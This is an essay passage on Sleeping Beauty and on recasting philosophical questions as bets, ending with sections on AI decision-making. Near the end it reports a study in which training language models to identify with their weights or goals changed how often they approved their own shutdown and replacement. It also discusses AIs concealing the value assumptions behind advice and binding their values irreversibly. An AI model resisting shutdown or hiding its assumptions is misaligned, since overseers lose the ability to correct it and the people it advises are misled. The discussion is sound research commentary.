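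A halfer can object that the Prince might have found Beauty asleep, whereas Beauty could not have observed herself asleep. The Prince's credence also depends on how he came to be there. If he knows that a guide who knows the schedule always brings him to an awakening, choosing one at random after tails, then finding her awake gives him no evidence about the coin, and his credence stays at 1/2. Armstrong draws the same distinction with a sailor who has a child in one of two cities after heads and in both after tails. Finding a child when you search one city is evidence for tails, but being shown a child by someone who searched both is not.

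We can compare Beauty's credence with the visitor's in each case. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the unguided Prince picks Monday or Tuesday at random and arrives at the hour when she would be awake.

| Credence in heads when they meet | Prince picks a day at random | Guide brings him to an awakening |
|---|---|---|
| The Prince | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Halfer who follows Lewis | 1/2 | 2/3 |
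| Double halfer | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The thirder agrees with the Prince in both cases. When a guide brings him, her credence in heads rises from 1/3 to 1/2, because after tails the guide might have taken him to her other awakening. Lewis's halfer disagrees with the Prince in both cases, though she and the Prince have the same information. Neal uses imaginary companions in the same way, and thinks such a disagreement should make you question your reasoning.

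The double halfer, who follows Builes's rule of conditioning only on what she learns about the world at large, also agrees with the Prince. But when he picks a day at random, her credence in heads falls to 1/3 whether or not he appears, because after tails she will have one awakening with him and one without. As with the lamp, she knows in advance which way her credence will move.

These cases make the best argument for 1/3 that doesn't involve money, but 1/3 has consequences that are hard to accept in a large universe. Builes describes a case by Hannes Leitgeb in which a random event early in history determined whether the universe would expand forever or repeat itself endlessly. A thirder becomes certain that history repeats itself, however small the nonzero chance of that was. Carlsmith accepts that SIA makes him certain of infinitely many observers and leaves him unsure how to compare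 infinite worlds. He suggests treating the Presumptuous Philosopher as an unwelcome result that may be better than the ways of avoiding it. Some people take the same view of the "repugnant conclusion" in ethics, which says that a huge population of barely good lives can be better than a smaller population of excellent ones.

To a decision theorist, the Prince is an ordinary bettor who buys at most one coupon. If he buys whenever he finds Beauty awake on his randomly chosen day, he will buy half the time after heads and every time after tails, so he should pay up to 67p. Even if Beauty shares his credence, her own price still depends on whether she adds up her winnings or averages them.

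### What probability theory leaves open

The blogger Ape in the Coat also appeals to probability theory alone, but concludes that Beauty shouldn't update when she wakes. One argument for this is that the outcomes of an experiment must exclude one another, and "tails and Monday" doesn't exclude "tails and Tuesday", since both awakenings happen in the same experiment. That leaves heads and tails as the only outcomes, and Beauty is certain to wake after either.

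He compares the thirder who follows EDT, and so counts the extra awakening twice, to someone mixing purple paint who adds the red before the blue and then again after it. DiGiovanni replies that beliefs and decisions serve different purposes, and that he never aimed to match the best advance plan.

Neither the paint comparison nor the argument about outcomes shows that Beauty should account for the extra awakening in her payoffs instead of her probabilities. Both awakenings after tails belong to one outcome when viewed from outside, but for Beauty, "today is Monday" and "today is Tuesday" exclude each other, and she is uncertain which is true. She can use the rules of probability to calculate once she has a list of possibilities, but those rules don't determine whether days belong on the list. Neal, Thomas and Walleghem use the same rules and get 1/3.

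Armstrong later came to think that different anthropic probabilities are answers to different questions. On this view, 1/3 is the correct answer to a question about awakenings and 1/2 to one about experiments. This leaves more room for belief than his 2011 claim that probabilities are merely tools. It won't satisfy Carlsmith, who wants to know about the world he is in, or a halfer who thinks only one of these questions is about the coin she is going to see.

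He also argues that the dispute arises only in cases with duplicates, and that people who know which person they are should update on their own survival as they would on any other evidence. Suppose you walked through a wood on one of two roads, and later learn that one of them was booby-trapped. You conclude that you took the other one, because you are alive. You would reach the same conclusion if you learned that one road had been blocked or painted bright pink, because you would have noticed. The reasoning is the same even though the trap would have killed you.

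The same reasoning applies to larger dangers. Armstrong argues that our surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was less risky, just as it would be if a nuclear war had left witnesses. He is replying to people who think the Cold War was riskier than our survival suggests, because nobody would be here to discuss it if it had gone badly. Bets also match beliefs again in these cases. When one person makes one purchase, there are no other winnings to add or average, so the most she will pay for a coupon is her credence that it will pay out.

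## Where else has a hard question been replaced by a choice?

Long before anyone discussed Sleeping Beauty, philosophers were using the prices people would pay for bets to explain what a credence is. Physicists, mathematicians and moral philosophers have also tried to replace questions about what is true with questions about what to choose. They have had mixed success, and none of the authors discussed here offers a general test of when the replacement works. The coupon suggests one, with four conditions:

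1. People can value the outcomes without first answering the original question.
2. Those who disagree about the question agree on everything else the calculation needs.
3. Nothing is at stake in the question except what to do.
4. There is a standpoint for judging plans that everyone accepts.

The case of a total utilitarian who buys coupons comes close to meeting all four conditions. She knows what a pound is worth to her whatever she believes about the day. Halfers and thirders agree that the coin is fair, and most of them accept Sunday as the time to plan. The case falls short mainly because some people also want to know how the coin landed. A selfish copy has a further problem, because she can't value the outcomes until she decides which people count as her.

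### Defining probability by choices

In his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it. He thought money bets were a poor measure, partly because an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many. So he started with a claim whose truth the person doesn't care about in itself, such as "this coin will land heads". Suppose she prefers apples to pears but doesn't mind whether she gets an apple on heads and a pear on tails, or the reverse. Her degree of belief in heads must then be 1/2. Ramsey could use this coin to measure how much she wants other things. If she likes something exactly as much as a toss between an apple and a pear, its value to her is halfway between theirs. Once he had a scale of value, he could use it to measure her other beliefs.

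In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a person's betting prices must obey the rules of probability to avoid a Dutch book, a set of bets that is sure to lose money. For example, someone who pays 60p for a coupon worth £1 if it rains, and another 60p for one worth £1 if it doesn't, has spent £1.20 to get £1 back whatever the weather. De Finetti thought a probability was nothing more than a betting price.

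Leonard Savage went further in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by deriving probabilities and utilities together from a person's preferences between acts. An act, such as taking an umbrella, has a consequence in each state of the world, such as rain or sunshine. Savage proved that if someone's preferences satisfy certain conditions, she chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility, with exactly one set of probabilities. One condition is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (Wallace 2009) points out that the conditions don't connect her probabilities to the world. She could satisfy them all and still be 99% confident that an apparently fair coin will land heads.

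Savage also assumed that a prize is worth the same to the person choosing in every state. To see why this matters, suppose two farmers can each buy a coupon that pays £1 if the summer is dry. Ann thinks a dry summer is as likely as a wet one, but her crops fail in dry summers, so a pound is worth twice as much to her then. Bob thinks a dry summer is twice as likely as a wet one, and a pound is worth the same to him in both.

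| | Credence in a dry summer | Expected gain at price *x* | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/2 | ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = 1 − 3*x*/2 | 67p |
| Bob | 2/3 | ⅔(1 − *x*) − ⅓*x* = ⅔ − *x* | 67p |

These are the same sums that a halfer who follows EDT and a thirder who follows CDT use for Beauty's coupon, although neither farmer has lost any memories. If a bet pays *a* pounds in a dry summer and *b* in a wet one, Ann values it at *a* + *b*/2 and Bob at two-thirds of that, so they accept and refuse exactly the same bets. Savage's method would therefore give them both a credence of 2/3 in a dry summer, which is wrong for Ann.

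Robert Aumann raised this problem in a letter to Savage in 1971. He imagined a man whose beloved wife is about to have a dangerous operation. The man may think her survival is as likely as a coin landing heads, but still rather bet on her survival than on heads, because the money would mean little to him if she died.

Other prizes don't entirely avoid the problem. Matolcsi, in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, begins with the chance of hyperinflation, which is hard to measure with dollars because hyperinflation would make them nearly worthless. He then tries chocolate. At each awakening, Beauty can choose to receive a piece if the coin landed heads, or a piece if a fresh random number between 0 and 1 is below *p*. Her credence in heads is supposed to be the value of *p* at which she doesn't mind which she chooses. If eating two pieces and forgetting both is twice as good as eating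 one, *p* is 1/3. If it is only as good as eating one, she cares about her chance of getting at least one piece, so

½*p* + ½[1 − (1 − *p*)²] = ½

and *p* is about 0.38. If the researchers used the same random number at both awakenings, *p* would be 1/2. So her supposed credence in heads depends on how much she enjoys repeated chocolate and on how the researchers generate random numbers.

Matolcsi's best candidate for a prize is a happy planet that appears somewhere far away, which works for questions about rain or inflation. But if the question is whether we live in a simulation, we would have to decide whether the planet appears inside or outside the simulation. He concludes that probabilities are useful for everyday questions but not for the strangest ones.

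Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage gave people a reason to follow the rules of probability and a practical way to measure their beliefs from their choices. But choices reveal a person's beliefs only if we already know how she values the prizes in each outcome.

### Betting when every result happens

Quantum mechanics gives each possible result of a measurement a number called its weight. According to the Born rule, the weight is the probability that the result will occur. But in the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every result occurs in its own branch of the universe, and the observer splits into successors who see different results, so it is unclear how a weight could be a probability.

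In 1999, David Deutsch proposed asking instead how a rational person who expects to split would bet. Wallace developed this into a formal proof that she must bet as if the weights were probabilities. Suppose a measurement will give "up" with weight 2/3 and "down" with weight 1/3, and a coupon pays £1 to each successor who sees "up". The proof goes roughly as follows.

The argument begins with a simpler measurement whose two results have equal weight. The person can bet on "up" or on "down". After either bet, her successors could erase the record of the result and keep only their winnings. Both bets would then leave one branch with a prize and one without, with equal weights. If she cares only about the prizes, she should therefore value the two bets equally.

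In the unequal measurement, the successor who sees "up" could make another measurement that splits that branch in two without changing the prize. There would then be three branches of weight 1/3, two of them with prizes. The coupon is therefore worth as much as one that pays on two of three equally weighted results. Three coupons that each paid £1 on a different one of these results would together pay £1 in every branch. If each pound is worth as much to her as the last, one such coupon is worth 33p, and the original coupon is worth 67p.

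Wallace assumes that a person about to split doesn't care about extra splitting if it leaves everyone's prize the same. Someone who counted branches equally would care, because she would pay 50p for the coupon while there were two branches and 67p if one of them split. Wallace replies that nobody could follow this rule, because people split trillions of times a second and branches have no exact number. He also assumes that the person before the split doesn't disagree with her successors about what they should do. This assumption resembles Armstrong's principle of consistency over time.

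Most people assume that we should match our credences to known chances, as Thomas does in his argument about Beauty. Wallace claims to derive the corresponding rule for quantum weights. If his proof works, many-worlds theorists have an advantage over other decision theorists.

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, objects that a rational person may care about her successors in some other way. He imagines that a shark has bitten off his right leg and surgeons offer to replace it with a reversed copy of his left one. He would accept a small risk of waking up worse off. Then he learns that they will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up with no legs. This bothers him much more than the risk did, and imagining the copy in a branch with a very low weight doesn't make him feel better.

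Someone with this attitude might refuse to harm any successor for a modest benefit to the others. She wouldn't pay anything for the coupon, because the successor who sees "down" is certain to lose money. Wallace requires that a small enough change in the options not reverse her preference. A strict version of her rule violates this requirement, because a harmful branch matters to her however low its weight. Price regards such conflicts as a reason to question the axioms. To value the outcomes, she must decide whether a low-weight branch is like an unlikely event or like a real person in trouble, which is close to the question the proof was supposed to answer.

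Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, agrees with Price that a person who is about to split has nothing to be uncertain about. She treats each branch's weight as a measure of how much the person should care about their successor in that branch. This makes it harder to defend Deutsch's assumption that how a physicist measures a given quantity doesn't matter if the prizes are the same. Greaves therefore accepts as a basic principle that people should care about branches in proportion to their weights, and uses Deutsch's argument only to show that the principle is coherent.

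Physicists also need probabilities to test their theories. If every possible series of results occurs in some branch, seeing one of them is not obviously evidence for quantum mechanics. Greaves considers this problem a separate reason the many-worlds interpretation needs something like probability, and Wallace leaves it to other work. In *One world versus many* (2009), Kent endorses a related point by the philosopher David Albert, that a good reason to act as if the world were a certain way doesn't show that it is that way.

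Another dispute is about what the proof assumes. Physicists identify branches through decoherence, a process that makes the interference between them negligible. *Decoherence and Probability* (2024) describes an objection by Wojciech Zurek and David Baker that the betting argument is circular because it assumes decoherence, which seems to rely on the Born rule. *Incoherent?* (2025) concedes that the argument would be circular if betting were the only justification for ignoring the small interference terms, but says there is another.

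*Against Many Worlds* (2026) asks why anyone should be rational in the way these arguments require. Answering that a person who is rational in this way will probably do better requires first showing that the weights are probabilities. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) defends adding the Born rule as a law, arguing that single-history theories also include a probability law without explaining it. According to *Unified Quantum Dynamics* (2025), which favours a different approach, no derivation of the Born rule is generally accepted.

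### Parfit on dividing a person

Philosophers discussed people who split long before they applied decision theory to many worlds. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines that surgeons divide his brain and put one half in the body of each of his two identical brothers. Both people who wake up have his memories and character. If only one half had survived, Parfit would say that he had survived. But he can't be both people, since they are different from each other, and he has no reason to say that he is one rather than the other. It would also be odd to say that he has died, when the only difference is that the second half survived as well.

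Parfit concluded that when one person becomes two, "Will it be me?" is an empty question, because we already know everything that will happen. He asked instead what matters when we survive. His answer is that our memories, intentions and character continue, as they do in both people.

This makes planning possible. Suppose Parfit could spend £30 before the operation to save one of the two people from a loss of £50. If he cares about each of them as much as he would ordinarily care about his own future, he should do it, and he doesn't have to decide whether that person will be him. Price makes a similar point with a man whose choice will affect several children, and who wants them all to be as happy as possible. If he learns he will be reincarnated as one of them, he has no reason to choose differently.

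Armstrong takes people's values as given and calculates what they should do, whereas Parfit tries to change their values. An egoist who cares only about her own future can't value the outcomes of the operation until she knows who she will be. Parfit tells her that she has been caring about the wrong thing. If he persuades her, she can choose without knowing who she will be, but if he doesn't, she still needs to know.

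Even people who agree with Parfit have to decide whether two successors matter twice as much as one. Beauty similarly has to choose between adding up her winnings and averaging them.

Personal identity also seems to matter when there is nothing to choose. In *The Self and the Future* (1970), Bernard Williams imagines being told that he will be tortured tomorrow, after losing all his memories and being given someone else's. He thinks he would still be afraid. A person in that position wants to know whether he will feel the pain, even if he can't do anything about it.

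### Betting on mathematics

Someone who knows the rules of arithmetic may still be unsure whether a very distant digit of π is a 7. The standard theory of probability doesn't allow this uncertainty, because it requires her to be certain of everything that follows logically from what she knows. De Finetti's test has the same problem, because if the digit is a 3, anyone who could calculate it could take her money.

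In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues relaxed the test by limiting who can place the bets. They imagine a market that sets daily prices for coupons on mathematical statements, each worth £1 if the statement is true, while a separate process keeps proving theorems. A trader is any strategy for buying and selling that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly. It exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited, counting at each stage only the outcomes that the proofs so far haven't ruled out. The market's prices are good credences if no trader can exploit it.

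For example, suppose the market always charges 20p for a coupon on the next digit in a series being a 7, and the digits are too hard to calculate in advance. If a tenth of them are 7s, a trader that sells a coupon on each digit makes an average of 10p per sale. To avoid exploitation, the market must eventually bring its price close to 10p, unless a fast strategy can find a pattern in the digits.

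Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can set such prices. It keeps a growing list of traders and limits how much each can lose. Every day it combines their orders into those of a single trader and finds prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. In the long run the prices follow the rules of probability, and they often reflect a pattern among provable statements long before anyone has proved the individual cases.

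This is the clearest success among these examples because the traders only want money, a pound is worth the same to them whether or not the digit is a 7, and nobody has to decide how many copies to count. The test replaces only the question of how confident to be in a statement before there is a proof, and a proof still settles whether the statement is true.

But the test applies only to the long run. A market that passes it can set any prices for the first million days, so its prices don't show how confident a mathematician should be about a particular conjecture today. Some statements can't be proved or disproved from a given set of axioms, so their coupons never pay out. Different markets that pass the test can settle on different prices for them. The algorithm is also far too slow to use in practice.

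Logical induction is relevant to updateless decision theory as well, because Dai's agent needs credences about what programs will do. But the agent also needs to know what would happen if its own program returned a different output, and logical induction doesn't determine that.

### Probability as how much we care

An updateless agent keeps the weights it initially gives to possible worlds, which raises the question of what those weights mean. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai considers four answers. The weights could express beliefs about which world is real, if only one is, or about which world we are in, if all of them are real. They could also measure how real each world is, or how much we care about it.

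To Dai, the weights seem arbitrary in all four. He considers a universal prior of the kind used in Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to worlds that shorter computer programs can produce. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and before making any observations we have no basis for choosing one. Matolcsi points out that in a sufficiently strange language, the shortest description of the world might include Bigfoot standing in the next room.

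Dai leans towards treating the weights as degrees of caring, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. The farmers example shows that the mathematics permits this. Expected utility multiplies a probability by a value, so Ann can move her factor of 2 from one to the other without changing any of her choices. This interchangeability made it difficult for Savage to measure belief, but it also allows Dai to do without belief.

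A reader objected that people could then choose to care only about worlds in which everything goes well. Dai replied that people don't have those values. He asked whether the reader would spend all his money on lottery tickets if someone proved that every possible world was real. If not, Dai argued, the reader already cares more about simple worlds. A £2 ticket with a 1 in 10 million chance of winning £1 million is worth about 10p to a person who values money equally in every world. To buy it for the money, she would have to value a pound about 20 times as much in the worlds where she wins. Few people have that preference, but under Dai's interpretation someone who did would not be making a mistake about the odds.

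Garrabrant has suggested that no possible world is more real than any other. He gives more weight to simple worlds because he finds it more beautiful and important when good lives arise from simple laws. One might then ask why we find ourselves in such a simple world. He answers that the question makes no sense, because it assumes there is a measure of how likely each world is. His position is consistent, but it doesn't explain why our world is simple, which many people want explained.

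The caring interpretation also makes some disagreements harder to settle. If a friend thinks there is a 50% chance of Bigfoot in the next room, we can show him how many rooms people have looked in without finding Bigfoot. If he says instead that he cares as much about the worlds with Bigfoot as about all the others, we can only ask whether he really does. Physicists can calculate Greaves's weights, but Dai has to get his from moral philosophy, and he admits that this may add another hard problem to "the pile of problems called 'values'".

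### Consciousness

In some choices, we can't say what the outcomes are worth without answering the original question. Suppose a cook can spend £1 to stun a lobster before boiling it. She would pay £20 to spare a conscious animal that much pain, and nothing if the animal feels nothing. She should stun the lobster if she thinks there is more than a 5% chance that it is conscious. Treating the question as a decision helps a little, because she only needs to know whether her credence is above or below 5%. But she still needs a credence, and the choice doesn't provide one.

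Beauty could avoid this difficulty because the coin had a known chance of landing heads. Nobody knows of a similar chance that lobsters are conscious, and people who disagree about lobsters often disagree about what would count as evidence. So they have no agreed odds to start from, unlike in Beauty's case, where everyone accepted the same odds on Sunday.

The problem can also enter the coupon calculation itself. Suppose that after tails, the incubator creates one ordinary person and one duplicate with electronic neurons, who makes all the same choices. Suppose too that a total utilitarian gives probability *q* to the duplicate's being conscious. If it isn't, the money it wins does nobody any good. Her expected gain from the policy of buying is therefore

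½(1 − *x*) + ½*q*(1 − *x*) − ½*x*

and she should pay up to (1 + *q*)/(2 + *q*). This is 50p if she is sure the duplicate feels nothing, 60p if she is undecided and 67p if she is sure it is conscious. She has avoided the question of how likely tails is now that she is awake, but she can't set a price without a view about consciousness.

One could try to treat this as a question about values too. Brian Tomasik, who writes the website Reducing Suffering, has argued that there is no hidden fact about which systems are conscious, and that we have to decide which kinds of process we care about. If he is right, the cook only needs to ask herself how much she cares about nervous systems like a lobster's. But most people who would spare the lobster would do so because it might be in pain, not because they care about its kind of nervous system. If it does feel pain, that is true whether or not anyone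 has a decision to make about it.

### Uncertainty between moral theories

In most of these examples, part of the original problem became a question about values. A person who is unsure which moral theory is right can't shift her problem this way, because it is already about values. She also doesn't need to recast it as a decision, because she was already asking what to do.

Suppose Beauty gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and to average utilitarianism among her copies. Total utilitarianism recommends paying up to 67p for the coupon, and average utilitarianism up to 50p. If the price is 60p, buying it gains 0.10 units of total welfare and loses 0.10 units of average welfare. This looks like a tie, but only if the two kinds of unit are equally important. If one unit of average welfare is worth *r* units of total welfare, the highest price she should pay is

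(2 + *r*)/(3 + 2*r*).

She could choose *r* by matching the theories in a world with one person, where total and average welfare are the same. Then *r* is 1 and the price is 60p. But she could also match them in a world of ten people, where giving somebody a pound raises the average by a tenth as much as the total. Then *r* is 10 and the price is about 52p. Neither theory determines which world to use, because each was designed to rank outcomes, not to be compared with the other.

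The choice has large effects outside this example. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord showed in 2017 that if people maximize expected moral value using one common way of comparing theories, total utilitarianism and some similar views come to dominate their decisions as the number of lives at stake grows. This happens even if they think these views are probably wrong.

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord propose a different solution for theories that we can't otherwise compare. They rescale each theory so that its values vary by the same amount across the available options. If Beauty's only options are to buy or refuse, the two theories then have equal influence, and she faces a tie at every price between 50p and 67p. Another proposal, to follow whichever theory seems most likely, gives her no answer when her credences are equal, and the slightest change in them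 could move the highest price she would pay by 17p.

Some moral theories don't have a scale. If a theory holds that gambling is always wrong, no amount of money would make the coupon worth buying, and there is no obvious way to average this prohibition with the other theories. Before the experiment, Beauty could choose a rule for dealing with moral uncertainty, but to judge which rule leads to the best results, she would need to know what makes a result good, and total and average utilitarians disagree about that.

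## Could an AI use this method on unresolved philosophical questions?

In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), Dai argued that anyone who wants to build a safe AI must either solve most of the unsolved problems in philosophy or work out what philosophy is and how to program an AI to do it. He thought people had only decades to do so and wasn't optimistic, but he considered the second task slightly easier and looked for small ways to start on it. Recasting a question as a decision is a natural candidate, because once someone has set up the decision, most of what remains is calculation.

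Dai's main example of philosophical progress is decision theory. People started with no concept of probability, learned to calculate expected values and update their beliefs, and later found cases where updating seems to be a mistake. Dai thought that an AI programmed to update on its observations and maximize expected utility could never discover that updating was wrong, even if it were highly intelligent. Similarly, an AI that could only recast questions as decisions might be unable to recognise a question that the method doesn't fit.

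*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (April 2026) offers a more hopeful view. Williamson, a philosopher, holds that philosophy is a science whose methods overlap with those of other sciences, and that it advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers. If he is right, AIs that can automate science should also be able to automate philosophy, with many instances working on parts of a problem at once. The post's author still thinks Dai is more likely to be right that philosophy's methods differ from those of science.

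One commenter on the post replies that Solomonoff induction gives an imperfect formal account of science, and logic and set theory give one of mathematics, but philosophy has no such account. Another says that mathematicians can agree on a definition and move on, whereas philosophers also have to ask whether their categories are the right ones. Sleeping Beauty supports the second point, since halfers and thirders disagree about how to treat the days in a list of possibilities.

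### A procedure, and the coupon at 60p

With the coupon as a model, an AI could follow these steps:

1. State the decision: who is choosing, when they make their plan, what the options are and what each one leads to.
2. List the inputs that all sides accept, such as the odds of a fair coin. If these are too few to compare the options, stop and say so.
3. Work out the best plan under each answer to the disputed question, and under each set of values that the people affected might hold.
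4. Report any option that all the plans recommend.
5. If the plans differ, name the value judgement or other assumption responsible, and leave that choice to the people it affects.

Suppose that on Sunday Beauty asks an AI whether to buy 60p coupons at every awakening or at none. Halfers and thirders accept the same description of the experiment and agree on Sunday about the odds, so their dispute doesn't affect which advance plan is best. The best plan can still depend on whether Beauty adds up her winnings or averages them, and the AI can check this at several prices.

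| Price | Expected gain if she adds | Expected gain if she averages | What the AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45p | +32.5p | +5p | Buy |
| 60p | +10p | −10p | Depends on her values |
| 70p | −5p | −20p | Refuse |

At 60p, the AI should give her both figures and let her choose. It should also tell her that the dispute between 1/2 and 1/3 makes no difference, provided she accepts Sunday's plan as the standard. A determined halfer doesn't accept that standard, so the AI has to list that assumption too.

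The AI could go wrong at the third step by asking what each kind of Beauty would do on waking. Of the four combinations of credence and decision theory, only the halfer who follows CDT refuses to buy at 60p. The AI might report a three-to-one majority for buying, though one of the three, the thirder who follows EDT, counts the second awakening twice.

Agreement at the fourth step covers only the values the AI thought to include. At 45p, Beauty should buy under either way of counting, but Armstrong's Anti-Beauty, whose two copies hate each other, would still refuse. For some questions, the AI should stop at the second step. It can't tell the cook whether to stun the lobster, because people disagree about the odds that lobsters are conscious.

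### Software that forgets

An AI may face Beauty's situation, which people face only in thought experiments, in its ordinary work. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that developers often have good reasons to make an AI forget. One example, from Conitzer, is a driving assistant that intervenes whenever a human driver makes a serious error. It has to judge how skilled the driver is, but it is not allowed to store information about her.

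Suppose that half of all drivers make one such error per trip and the other half make two. Each intervention does 60 units of harm with a careful driver, whom it distracts, and 40 units of good with a careless one. Over 200 trips, the assistant will see 100 errors by careful drivers and 200 by careless ones. If it always intervenes, the total benefit is

200 × 40 − 100 × 60 = 2,000 units.

This decision has the same structure as the 60p coupon, with two kinds of driver in place of the coin. The value judgement is easier here, because a manufacturer that wants to prevent as much harm as possible will add up the results of all the interventions.

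*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes other cases. A medical AI that looks for blood donors might have to delete what it learns about the people it turns down, because people would otherwise be reluctant to share their medical histories. Testers who want to know how an AI will behave in the real world need it to be unable to tell a simulation from reality, and to forget whether it has been in a simulation before. Such an AI is in much the same position as the absent-minded driver.

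Finding the best plan can also be much harder in these problems than it is for the coupon. The absent-minded driver's best plan is the highest point of a simple curve. With more situations and options, the formula becomes a large polynomial in many variables. Finding its highest point is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problems grow. Tewolde and colleagues built a set of 61 problems and tried Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best answer if it finishes. It finished only on tiny problems.

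They therefore looked for what they call CDT equilibria, the plans that an agent using CDT and generalised thirding can ratify. The most successful algorithms used regret matching. A program using this method keeps a running total, for each action, of how much better that action would have done than the current plan. It then chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals. These algorithms were often orders of magnitude faster than the standard ones, and the plans they found were at least as good.

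But a ratifiable plan can be poor, as in Conitzer's game without a coin. An AI that uses such a shortcut should say that small changes can't improve its plan, but that the plan may not be the best one.

### Software with copies

Companies can run many copies of a language model at once, so the copies' choices may be linked as Beauty's are. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that copies of one model tend to have similar beliefs, especially if they continue from the same initial reasoning. This shared reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities they gave. Two copies that start separately from the same question are therefore less closely matched than Beauty on Monday and Beauty on Tuesday.

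Even exact copies that read the same prompt may differ on whether to buy the coupon, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Each copy has the same probability of buying it. They resemble the absent-minded driver, who rolls a new die at each exit, so the plan for such an AI should specify a probability for each act.

Models that aren't copies need some other evidence that they will choose alike. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures the similarity of two agents in part by how often they give the same answers to questions about decision theory. Two random agents would agree about 34% of the time. The paper reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. Finding such evidence is close to Armstrong's problem of linking agents who are not identical. A high rate of agreement on these questions doesn't guarantee that two models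 will agree on the decision they face, especially once one of them relies on the agreement.

### How the procedure can mislead

An AI could do the calculation correctly but fail to say which values it assumed. If it adds up Beauty's winnings without saying so and tells her to buy at 60p, she may never learn that averaging them gives the opposite advice. The omission is harder to detect if the values are the AI's own and depend on what it means by "me".

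Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, show how easily training can set that meaning. They trained five versions of each of five language models, using 1,200 short dialogues per version to teach it that "I" referred to one thing: the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or value judgements. They then described to the models another deployment identical to their own and asked whether it was them. Before training, fewer than 1% of responses were yes. Afterwards, the figure was 70% for versions trained to identify with their weights, 80% for goals, 83% for preferences and 0% for the running process.

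The training also changed what the models chose. In one scenario, a maintainer proposed to shut down the current deployment and give its work to an identical one. The original models approved 47% of the time, and the versions that identified with their weights approved 74%. The scenarios were imagined, so these choices may not predict what a model would do in a real one.

Hao and Ho didn't offer the models any bets, but their results suggest what could happen with the coupon. A selfish AI that regards every copy of its weights as "me" would add up both winnings after tails and pay up to 67p. One that identifies with the present process would count only one and pay up to 50p. A developer who never considered the question could therefore set the price just by describing to the model what it is.

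Another danger is that an AI will commit itself to a plan before anybody has examined the values behind it. An updateless agent keeps to its original policy, so a mistake in those values would be permanent. Suppose an AI decides to average its winnings and binds all its future copies to refuse coupons at 60p. If it later concludes that the winnings should be added together, its refusals will cost it an average of 10p per experiment by its new standard, and it will be unable to change them.

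Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (July 2026) gives reasons to expect such mistakes. He thinks people are bad at philosophy, overestimate their ability and don't understand its nature well enough to know how to improve. He also thinks they tend to adopt partial solutions too confidently. But they have somehow made progress over very long periods, so he wants to preserve the conditions for further progress and avoid giving anyone or anything the power to derail it permanently.

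In the discussion of the post, a reader suggested limiting future changes by the values of people in 2026, but then pointed out that if past civilizations had done the same, they might have locked in the belief that wives should obey their husbands. Ord, who has argued for a long period of reflection before humanity makes irreversible choices, largely agreed with Dai. He warned that attempts to formalize this process could increase the chance of getting stuck in traps.

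That warning also applies to the procedure. An AI can reduce the risk by committing to a plan for one decision at a time and leaving its values open to revision. But it may then lose the $10,000 in Counterfactual Mugging, because the predictor can't rely on it to pay.

The AI might also treat a question as settled because one decision doesn't depend on it. At a price of 45p, Beauty can ignore both the dispute about her credence and the choice between adding and averaging. If the AI then records both questions as settled, it will have nothing useful to tell her when the price rises to 60p, or when she wants to know what a telescope reading is evidence for.

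Language models may make this error more likely by agreeing with one another. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes how David Freeborn, a professor there, gave various models the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which asks professional philosophers their positions on major questions. Most of the models often gave the same answers where the philosophers were divided. Freeborn suggests that training data and the developers' instructions may be responsible, and he hesitates to call the answers beliefs because a model may change them under pressure in conversation. Someone who got the same answer from five models might think the question was settled, though the models may have learned that answer from the same texts. For the same reason, a thousand instances working on a philosophical problem may be less useful than a thousand independent researchers.

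### Tests on decision theory

The main test of how language models handle such problems grew out of a dataset that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. It covers Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice gives evidence about what a similar agent does or what a predictor expected. The current version, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Of these, 407 test ability and have correct answers, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. One asks whether a woman who is about to play the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem should buy a sleep mask. The other 130 questions ask about attitudes, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

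The 2024 study found that models that were better at decision theory, and more capable in general, were also more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Models' ability has since improved greatly. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the ability questions correctly.

The index also includes two harder tests. One asks models to rate arguments against philosophical and other positions, and compares their ratings with those of human experts. The other checks whether a model's answers are consistent, for example by asking one instance for the probability of A and another for the probability of A and B together, which should never be higher than the first. The best overall score in August 2026 was 73.6 out of 100, from Claude Opus 5, while Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model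 could reach about 91. Cooper rated nearly all the arguments in the first test, so it partly measures agreement with one researcher, although other experts' ratings were fairly close to hers.

These results suggest that current models can often work out what a given theory recommends in a standard problem, but are less reliable at judging whether an argument is good. An AI would need to make that judgement when listing the inputs that all sides accept. Neither test measures whether a model points out a value judgement without being asked.

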